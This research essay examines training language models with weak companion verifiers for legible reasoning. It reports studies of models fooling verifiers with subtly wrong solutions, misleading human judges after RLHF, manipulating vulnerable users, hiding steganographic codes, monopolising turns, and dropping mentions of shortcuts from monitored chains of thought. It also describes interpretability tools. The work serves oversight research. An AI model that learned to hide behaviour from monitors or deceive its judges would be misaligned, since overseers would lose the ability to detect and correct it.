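Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can easily switch to competitors. Using AI for safety research is different because the model doesn't have to attract customers. If the computing for that research cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise the figure to 11%. At that price, a company could afford a separate translator or a small model that reasons for a long time.

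That calculation assumes the tax doesn't grow much from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives a reason to doubt this. In the company's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. A developer who wanted the old level of monitorability might have to go back to one of those models, and would lose more capability by doing so as new models improved.

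## How can the capable model game its companion?

Training rewards the companion's score, and a model can raise that score without making its solutions easier for people to check. A developer who accepts lower accuracy in exchange for legibility may not get that legibility. The model's text may contain mistakes that the companion misses, or signals that only the companion understands. The model may also keep the companion out of the work, or stop mentioning behaviour that lowers its reward. All of this can happen without any intention to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.

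### Mistakes the companion misses

Kirchner and colleagues published two wrong solutions that show how these mistakes change as the companion improves. The verifier gave both high scores. The earlier one, from the start of round one, answers a problem about a boy who makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. It says that lemonade is a sweet drink and that relatives may have pressured the boy, but it never calculates how many glasses are left.

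The later one, from the end of round three, is about two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and gives each flatmate's share as $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need only three gallons and each should pay $75. Every other step is right, and the wrong quotient looks harmless because it is rounded up anyway.

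In the main game, the sneaky prover took longer to fool each new verifier, possibly only because it shared its weights with the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also trained separate attackers solely to fool the verifier. Two used the signed relative and correctness-gated rewards from the main comparison. They succeeded when 95% of their answers were wrong and their wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third was rewarded only with the verifier's score, and it succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%.

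Attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After round zero, no attacker beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps, the length of the correctness-only run. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, the size used in the main human test, remained vulnerable to two of the three attackers until round four.

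These tests measure how much effort an attack takes, and a longer attack might still have worked. Kirchner and colleagues call the tests far from complete and suggest adding attacks that use the verifier's internal workings. The attackers also came from the same model family as the prover, so attackers from a more capable family might find mistakes that these missed.

### Rewarding only the score

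Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without the helpful and sneaky roles. The prover's reward was the verifier's score alone, so a wrong solution received the same reward as an equally convincing right one. They call this iterative Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In each round, the prover trained until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right. The next verifier then trained on right and wrong solutions from every stage of that round.

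As the rounds went on, the collapse generally took longer to happen, so the verifiers had become harder to fool. Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's computing power improved most, while smaller ones and one as large as the prover improved less. But the improvement was partly specific to this kind of prover, since later verifiers only sometimes held out longer against attackers with the other two rewards.

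In the flawed pilot, the ten contractors did not become significantly better at judging the solutions over three rounds. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, which was one of the sizes that improved less. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method fails to help people. Still, a verifier can become harder to fool without the solutions becoming easier to read, so measuring its robustness can't replace a human test.

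Human judges have blind spots too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward meant to reflect human approval. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the answers correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. After training, the wrong programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that the judges wrote.

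Accuracy barely changed in that study, so persuasion may have been the easier way to earn reward. A model with more room to improve at its task might have earned more by answering correctly. But the capable model has the strongest incentive to exploit the companion's score on problems it can't solve, and Kirchner and colleagues found that ordinary training damaged legibility most on those problems.

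Later work found that this kind of persuasion can be selective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily have missed the manipulation.

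Training a model to be persuasive can help a judge if an opponent argues for the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Making the debaters more persuasive made both human and model judges more accurate. The debater arguing for the correct answer can point out the flaw in a persuasive wrong argument, whereas the verifier in a prover-verifier game reads one solution at a time and has to find the flaw without an opponent's help.

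The best response so far to wrong solutions that fool the verifier is to add them to the next verifier's training data, as Kirchner and colleagues did. This requires knowing the correct answers. The paint solution, for example, is useful training data only because someone knows the answer is $75. On problems without an answer key, the most convincing wrong solutions are the most likely to be labeled correct.

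### Codes that only the pair can read

The ELK contest's organisers worried that a model could hide messages in its choice of words. Image networks had already learned to do something similar without anyone intending it.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examines a system in which one network turns aerial photographs into street maps and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original photograph. A third network is trained to distinguish the generated maps from real ones, which pushes the first network to produce maps that look authentic.

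The first network hid details of the aerial photograph in the street map, as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people couldn't see but the second network could read. This let the second network recover the photograph exactly, which should be impossible from the visible map because it leaves out most of what the photograph contains. In one example, the photograph showed a roof with a pattern of dark spots, the map showed a plain area, and the recovered photograph had the spots back in place. The researchers could also add a faint pattern of their own to a map, and the second network would turn it into a different photograph of their choosing.

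By a rough calculation, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels can hide about 24 kilobytes in such a code, enough for a small compressed photograph. The picture has 196,608 colour values, three for each pixel, and each value can carry one bit by either staying the same or going up by one brightness level. No viewer would notice the change.

The code developed even though the system had an adversary, a network that looked for fake maps. This network checked only whether a map looked real, and a map with a faint pattern still looks real. An adversary prevents a code only if using the code makes the pair lose to the adversary.

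Codes can also develop when one model selects evidence for another. In selective rationalisation, a selector network picks a few words from a text, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone. The chosen words are supposed to show a person the reason for the classification. The two networks train together, and both are rewarded when the predictor is right.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Mo Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can fail. The selector reads the entire text, so it can work out the answer and signal it to the predictor. Suppose it picks a comma from every favourable beer review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The predictor learns the convention and classifies every review correctly, but a person who sees only a comma learns nothing about the beer. This resembles the leakage in concept models, where small differences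 between scores carry extra information.

Their fix adds a third network, which tries to classify the text from the words the selector left out. The selector loses reward when this network succeeds. If the selector picks only a comma, words such as "delicious" are left out and the third network classifies the review easily. The selector does better by choosing all the words that reveal the answer. The researchers also had the selector make its own explicit prediction before choosing words, and they report that the two changes together kept accuracy high and gave more complete selections.

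This doesn't rule out a code altogether. A selector could choose every informative word and still signal the answer through the pattern of its choices, for example by also selecting a comma. A person would then see real evidence, but the predictor might not be using it.

When a language model's companion is frozen, the two can't develop a code in the usual way because only one of them can learn, as with the fixed students of Milli and colleagues. But a frozen network can still respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. For partners that train together, West and colleagues suggested anchoring both to human language, though they haven't tested this.

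### Keeping the companion out of the work

In tandem training, the companion can't make mistakes if it never gets a turn. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the capable model makes no mistakes, and the companion makes a fatal mistake in 4% of the steps it writes. If a coin toss after each sentence decides who writes the next step, each step has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, and the pair succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

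If the capable model stops using full stops, it can keep its first turn until the end by joining the remaining steps with semicolons. The companion then writes only the steps before that turn, about one on average, and the pair succeeds about 96% of the time. Training would reinforce this habit, although the solutions would be no easier to follow. Random turns don't prevent this, because the model can still reduce the number of tosses even though it can't predict their results.

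Jiao and colleagues chose to switch between the models at word boundaries because they consider a word the largest unit whose boundaries the capable model can't easily avoid. A model can write fluent text without full stops or line breaks, but hardly without spaces. They rejected switching between tokens because a token is often only part of a word, and two models writing alternate fragments would garble many words.

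About a third of the tokens available to their model begin with a space, but a long mathematical formula may contain none of them, so they force another toss after 32 tokens without a word boundary.

Jiao and colleagues anticipated that a model might avoid handoffs in these ways, but they present no experiment in which one learned to. The closest they come to reporting one is a remark in an appendix that the limit of 32 "prevented monopoly behaviour in our early rollouts". That may only mean that one model kept its turn through a long formula, which can happen before any training. West and colleagues likewise state that random turns prevent tricks, but they do not test the claim.

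The capable model could probably avoid some forced tosses by writing more algebra and less explanation, because a turn lasts one word in ordinary prose but can last about 32 tokens in unspaced algebra. That would defeat the method's purpose. Jiao and colleagues found that their tandem-trained model used more connecting phrases than the ordinary one, so there is no sign that this happened. Their software already records which model wrote each token, so it would be easy to check directly by plotting whether the capable model's average turn length grows during training.

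### Moving the behaviour out of sight

If the companion penalises behaviour it finds in the capable model's chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty by changing the behaviour or by no longer mentioning it there.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

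Despite the 61% drop, the model may have admitted to only slightly fewer shortcuts. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase in the signs means it took 126 at the end, it would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a drop of only 10%. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. The model may often have gone from discussing a shortcut at length to mentioning it once. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even as the model took more shortcuts and mentioned fewer of them.

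Google compared this with a similar run that hid the reasoning from the grading, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but the runs were small and other differences between them could have contributed.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to the figures and adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on this than any other model in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. If that ability makes concealment easier to learn, the same accident might do less damage in another company's models.

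Hiding the reasoning from the companion doesn't fully protect it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, penalised models only for what appeared in their final output. The reasoning still became less revealing, and they identify two causes:

- The same weights write the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its output look good may start to write its reasoning in the same way.
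- The output follows from the reasoning. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, a reward for the output also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

Suppose a model can't justify one step of a proof. In some attempts it notes the gap in its private reasoning, and in others it writes "by symmetry" and continues. The confident attempts probably lead to smoother final proofs, which a companion scores more highly. Training then makes the notes rarer, even though the companion never saw them.

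Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each cause. One uses separate models for the reasoning and the output. The other applies the penalty for bad output only to the output's words and trains the reasoning on task success alone. With these changes, the models achieved a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

Other studies have found that models can learn to conceal their reasoning under pressure, although *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that light pressure made models more capable and better behaved.

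### Which defences have researchers tested?

| Defence | Main target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the companion | Private codes | Milli and colleagues compared fixed and changing students, and only the fixed ones led to readable examples |
| Retrain the companion each round | Exploited mistakes | Kirchner and colleagues found that attacks generally took longer against later verifiers |
| Add an adversary | Exploited mistakes and codes | It worked in small picture games, word selection and grade-school mathematics, but not in CycleGAN |
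| Use a varied pool of companions | Habits that suit one companion | West and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues propose it, without a test of legibility |
| Leave private reasoning unpenalised | Concealment | Mentions of shortcuts held steady in Google's comparison run, but Drori and colleagues found that output penalties can still affect reasoning |

Kirchner and colleagues freeze the verifier within each round, retrain it between rounds and give the prover an adversarial role. Nobody has properly separated the effects of the adversarial role and the retraining. The version with the role made solutions easier for people to judge, and the version without it showed no such gain. But the first result comes from the main study of 75 contractors and the second from the pilot, so the difference could be due to differences between the human tests. A fair comparison would use verifiers of the same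 size and show the same people solutions from both versions.

The most obvious gap in the research is training with a varied pool of companions. A varied pool should discourage text that exploits one companion's quirks, because the same text would fail with the others. But the results of Williams and colleagues suggest that if the capable model can tell which companion it has, it can learn a separate trick for each one. In tandem training, the companion's own words may reveal which one it is. The pool would therefore need companions that the model can't easily tell apart, or the test would need a companion not used in training. Feng and colleagues did train with three partners and test with new ones, but their partners were stronger than the model in training, and they measured teamwork.

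Leaving the reasoning unpenalised is the only defence here that limits what the companion can influence. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need its reasoning to detect misbehaviour. The rule is good for that purpose, but it limits a companion meant to change how the model solves problems. If the companion scores only the final solution, it influences the method mainly through the two effects that Drori and colleagues identified: a preference for readable solutions might spread to the reasoning, and reasoning that leads to readable solutions might become more common. Their remedies reduce the risk of concealment by weakening these effects, which also removes much of the companion's chance to change the model's strategy.

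## Has anyone looked inside, and how could one tell?

A capable model's score can't show whether training with a companion changed its internal strategy. The main results of the prover-verifier and tandem experiments are about what the models write and how often they are right. None of those results compares the internal computation of matched models trained with and without a companion.

### What scores on the text can establish

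A model that only retells its solution in a legible form can produce the same text as one that has really changed its strategy, so no measure based only on text from ordinary runs can distinguish the two. Such measures can still rule out some possibilities. If people can reliably check a model's solutions, including ones written to deceive them, training has produced more than surface agreement. If a companion from another developer can continue the work, the model and its original companion probably aren't using a private code. Predictability is weaker evidence, because a companion can predict a familiar phrase without being able to check the claim it introduces.

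Jiao and colleagues have come closest to making the right comparison. Their tandem-trained and ordinary models differed mainly in whether a companion took part in training, and were about equally accurate alone. In overall word use, the tandem-trained model was 37% closer to the companion than the ordinary model was. Of the tokens whose frequency ordinary training had changed most, 91% moved back towards the companion's usage. These results describe only the models' output, but the code is public, so another team could train the same pair and examine their internals.

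### A few words can carry the gain

An average over all the words in a solution can also miss the ones that matter. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Its next-token predictions were almost identical at more than 80% of positions, and at more than 98% in one version.

To find out how much the other positions mattered, the researchers had one model write a solution but took a token from the other wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. On AIME 2024 problems, the untrained model scored about 8% on its own. It scored over 25%, about as well as the trained model, when the trained model supplied an average of 38 tokens per solution, roughly 4% of the text. When the trained model wrote and the untrained one supplied 29 tokens, the score fell from 25.5% to about 8%.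 A more heavily trained version scored 44.8%, and it took 173 tokens from the untrained model to erase that gain.

This is a problem for measures such as token overlap. If two models overlap completely at 95% of positions and by only 50% at the rest, their average overlap is 97.5%, slightly more than Jiao and colleagues found between their tandem-trained model and its companion. An average that high is possible even if the models differ at every decision that determines how the problem gets solved.

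Training rarely introduced new options at the important positions. More than 80% of the time, the token the trained model preferred was already among the untrained model's top three. Meng and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly steers a model towards lines of reasoning it could already follow. If companion training works the same way, a change of strategy might consist of a few early choices, such as starting a proof with "For n = 1" instead of "Consider the series". That would still change how the model solves the problem, even if nearly all of its internal mechanisms stayed the same.

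Jiao and colleagues combine this kind of evidence with Arun Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) to suggest that a model may reason well partly because it uses a private dialect that looks like noise to readers. A developer can test this by removing the unreadable passages and letting the model answer from what remains. If accuracy fell, that would mean the model had been using those passages, and that a companion that discourages them is putting pressure on its reasoning as well as its style.

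### Editing the reasoning

If a model uses its written steps, changing a step should change the answer predictably. Suppose a model has to add 42 to three times 42. It writes 42 × 3 = 126, and a researcher changes 126 to 136 before it does the addition. A model that works from the text should answer 178, while one that had already computed the answer should still give 168. Any other answer suggests the edit only disrupted its calculation.

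The token swaps show why it matters which wrong answer a model gives. Most of the substitutes that Meng and colleagues inserted were plausible, and some meant the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced, but together they eliminated the gain from training. So a fall in accuracy after an edit shows that the model is sensitive to its text, but not that it uses the text's meaning. The swaps were a harsh test, since the substitutes came from a weaker model at the points where the two models disagreed most. Still, any editing experiment needs a control that rewords a step without changing its meaning.

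Even a well-controlled edit can mislead in either direction. A model that relies on the text may correct the false step, as Hong and colleagues recognised in their multiplication tests. A model may also work out 168 internally but then use the 136 written in the text. The edit shows what the model does when its text and its own calculation conflict, which isn't quite the same as what it does when they agree.

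### Comparing circuits and features

Studies of distillation have compared the internals of pairs of models to see whether training one to match the other's outputs also leads to matching mechanisms. The weaker model adapts in distillation, rather than the stronger one as in companion training, but the same methods can be used to study both.

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, and DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer student trained to match its predictions. The researchers chose two tasks for which others had already worked out GPT-2's circuits.

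One task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 preferred the right name (here, Mary) 94.8% of the time and the student only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The student may favour the name it has seen twice, though the researchers didn't test this. GPT-2 does much of this task with attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. Nineteen of the heads it uses are in the upper six layers, and no head in the student had taken over the role of picking out the right name.

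The other task is to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The student was right 87.3% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 94.0% of the time. A head in the student's layer 4 attended to the text in almost the same way as an important head in GPT-2's layer 9 (correlation 0.945).

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved this mechanism into an earlier layer. A simpler possibility is that the student had the head from the start and kept it. The student's layers started as copies of every other layer of GPT-2, possibly including layer 9, and the matching head is number 1 in both models.

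In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied how the same pair of models continues a series of numbers. Disabling the circuit they had identified destroyed this ability in both models, so each model needs the parts they found. The student had lost a head that attends to earlier numbers in the series, and it relied more heavily on fewer parts. They saw similar reorganisation in two other pairs of models and on the names task, for which Faumi and Sumanathilaka report a complete collapse. The two studies haven't settled how much of the circuit for the names task survives.

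A student trained to match a teacher's outputs can evidently preserve the teacher's mechanism, rearrange it or lose it, depending on the task. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) therefore also trains the student to match particular circuits in the teacher.

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and requires knowing which task to study. Model diffing is a broader search for differences between two related models. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then look for features that have appeared, disappeared or changed.

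Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied a set of features learned from GPT-2 to both models. The result depended heavily on which layers they compared. When they paired the student's last layer with the GPT-2 layer of the same number, the features corresponded poorly, scoring 0.086. When they paired layers at similar relative depths, the middle and late pairs scored about 0.53. This problem doesn't arise with two models that began as identical copies, like those of Jiao and colleagues, because their layers still line up.

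Features learned from one model can also miss whatever exists only in the other. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models together, so it can identify features that matter in only one. According to Haskins and Adams, Baek and Tegmark used crosscoders and found that distillation gives student models specialised reasoning features.

A new feature may only control headings or a phrase the model often uses, so it isn't enough to show that the model has a new method. Heads with similar attention patterns can also do different things. Some heads in DistilGPT-2 had attention patterns that correlated at up to 0.78 with those of GPT-2's name-picking heads, but they didn't help pick names. So after finding a difference, a researcher has to switch the feature off, or copy its activity from one run to another, and check whether the answer changes as expected.

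### Translating activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one point in the text, and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The two train together, and a description earns more reward when the reconstruction is closer.

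The finished tools explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the tool always guessed the average activation. The descriptions can also reveal plans. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then replaced "rabbit", most often with "mouse" or "house".

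So the descriptions have some causal connection to what the model does, but they also include made-up details. Given a passage about a dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

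A familiar weakness of this design is that the two models train together and so could settle on a private code. The researchers keep the language ordinary by first training both copies on written summaries and by penalising drift. But Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that accurate reconstruction can't guarantee a truthful description. If the writer swaps "cat" and "dog" everywhere and the reader swaps them back before reconstructing the numbers, the reconstruction is just as accurate, but the description misleads every person who reads it.

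Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader choose between a true account of a conversation and fluent false ones that differ in one or two claims. The tests used the publicly released tools for two open models, with about 95 conversations each. The result is the reader's gain over shuffled descriptions, as a percentage of the largest possible gain. For example, a reader who scores 0.40 with shuffled descriptions and 0.55 with the right ones, out of a maximum of 1, gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

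Readers could tell fairly well which conversation a description belonged to, but they were much worse at rejecting the close alternatives. A language model judge gained 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. A private code explained little of the failure, since both tools did badly and only one showed signs of such a code.

Another test is closer to the question of strategy. A hint in the prompt sometimes determined the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the researcher confirmed by rerunning the model without the hint. A simple probe could detect from the model's activity whether the hint had made the difference. The written descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could tell little from them about whether it had mattered. "It proved the formula by induction" and "it used a power series and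 then wrote up an induction" are also close alternatives with a shared theme, so these tools would probably not separate them reliably.

An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, may do better with a narrower question. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether four oracles could recover a secret word that a model had learned but never wrote. All four were more accurate when the researchers listed the possible words and had the oracle score each one. A researcher studying how a model did a sum could likewise list plausible methods for the oracle to score, though recognising a method may be much harder than recognising a word.

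For a calculation with known steps, a tool that reads out intermediate values may be more useful than a description. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into a list of words. They report, as a preliminary result, that it finds the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did.

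Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes better interpretability tools more urgent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into explaining networks completely and more into work that can help with safety soon. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are better for suggesting what to test than for proving which method a model used.

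### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment needs a task with at least two good methods, one of them much easier for a weak companion to follow. One candidate is the puzzle in which a traveller follows a table from town to town, with 200 towns and a route of 48 steps. A model can follow the route one town at a time, or it can work out where two steps lead from every town, then four, eight, 16 and 32, and combine the jumps of 16 and 32. A weak companion can easily continue a list of towns but would probably struggle to follow a table of jumps. The researcher also knows which intermediate results each method produces, and so what to look for inside the model.

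The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Start from one model that already uses the jumps most of the time and the town-by-town route occasionally. Otherwise training may only preserve a method that the companion could follow from the start.
2. Train several copies for correctness alone and several with a frozen companion. Two ordinary runs also differ inside, so the effect of the companion has to be larger than that difference.
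3. Train another group with a companion whose scores are shuffled among the solutions. This shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the training.
4. Compare models with equal solo accuracy. On 1,000 problems, the difference between two scores near 55% has an error of about 2.2 points, so the test needs more problems than that or a comparison problem by problem.
5. Build three further models whose behaviour is known in advance: one that works from its written list, one that finds the answer silently and then writes a correct list, and one that writes convincing lists containing false steps. If the tests can't separate these three, they can't say much about the others.

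The table shows what each outcome predicts for the companion-trained model.

| Test | Strategy change | Retelling | Surface agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar companion continues the work | Succeeds more often than with the ordinary model | Also succeeds more often, if the written steps are complete | Little or no improvement |
| People check solutions, including misleading ones | They judge more accurately | They judge more accurately | They approve more often without judging better |
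| A researcher changes a written step | The answer changes to match | The answer usually stays the same | No consistent match with the step's meaning |
| A researcher rewords a step | Little effect | Little effect | The companion's score may drop, if it depended on style or a code |
| The model must answer without writing | Accuracy may fall sharply | Accuracy stays high | About the same as the ordinary model |
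| A researcher compares the models inside | The towns along the route appear and affect the answer | The jumps still produce the answer, and the towns appear only for the write-up | Changes mainly affect wording and format |

The first two tests, approval and handoffs, can identify surface agreement but can't distinguish a change of strategy from a retelling. Editing a step and making the model answer without writing are better tests. If the model fails without writing, it can't have been finding the answer silently and explaining it afterwards. Success is less informative, because a model may be able to work silently and still use its written steps when it has them. The internal comparison can help here. If a probe can decode the final town from the model's activity before the model has written any of the route, and blocking that information changes the answer, the written route is probably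 a retelling.

The internal comparison would be easiest in small models, especially sparse ones like those Gao and colleagues trained. Small models are also the least able to work silently, so a change in their strategy might not carry over to a model like GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the experiment with longer and shorter routes would show whether the companion changes the method only when the model can't follow the route silently.

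The result may well be mixed. Suppose the answer follows an edited step on 300 of 1,000 problems for the ordinary model and on 600 for the companion-trained one. Then on at least 300 problems, the companion-trained model depends on its written steps where the ordinary model does not. On the 400 problems where the companion-trained model's answer doesn't follow the edit, a reader still can't assume that the written steps show how the model found the answer.
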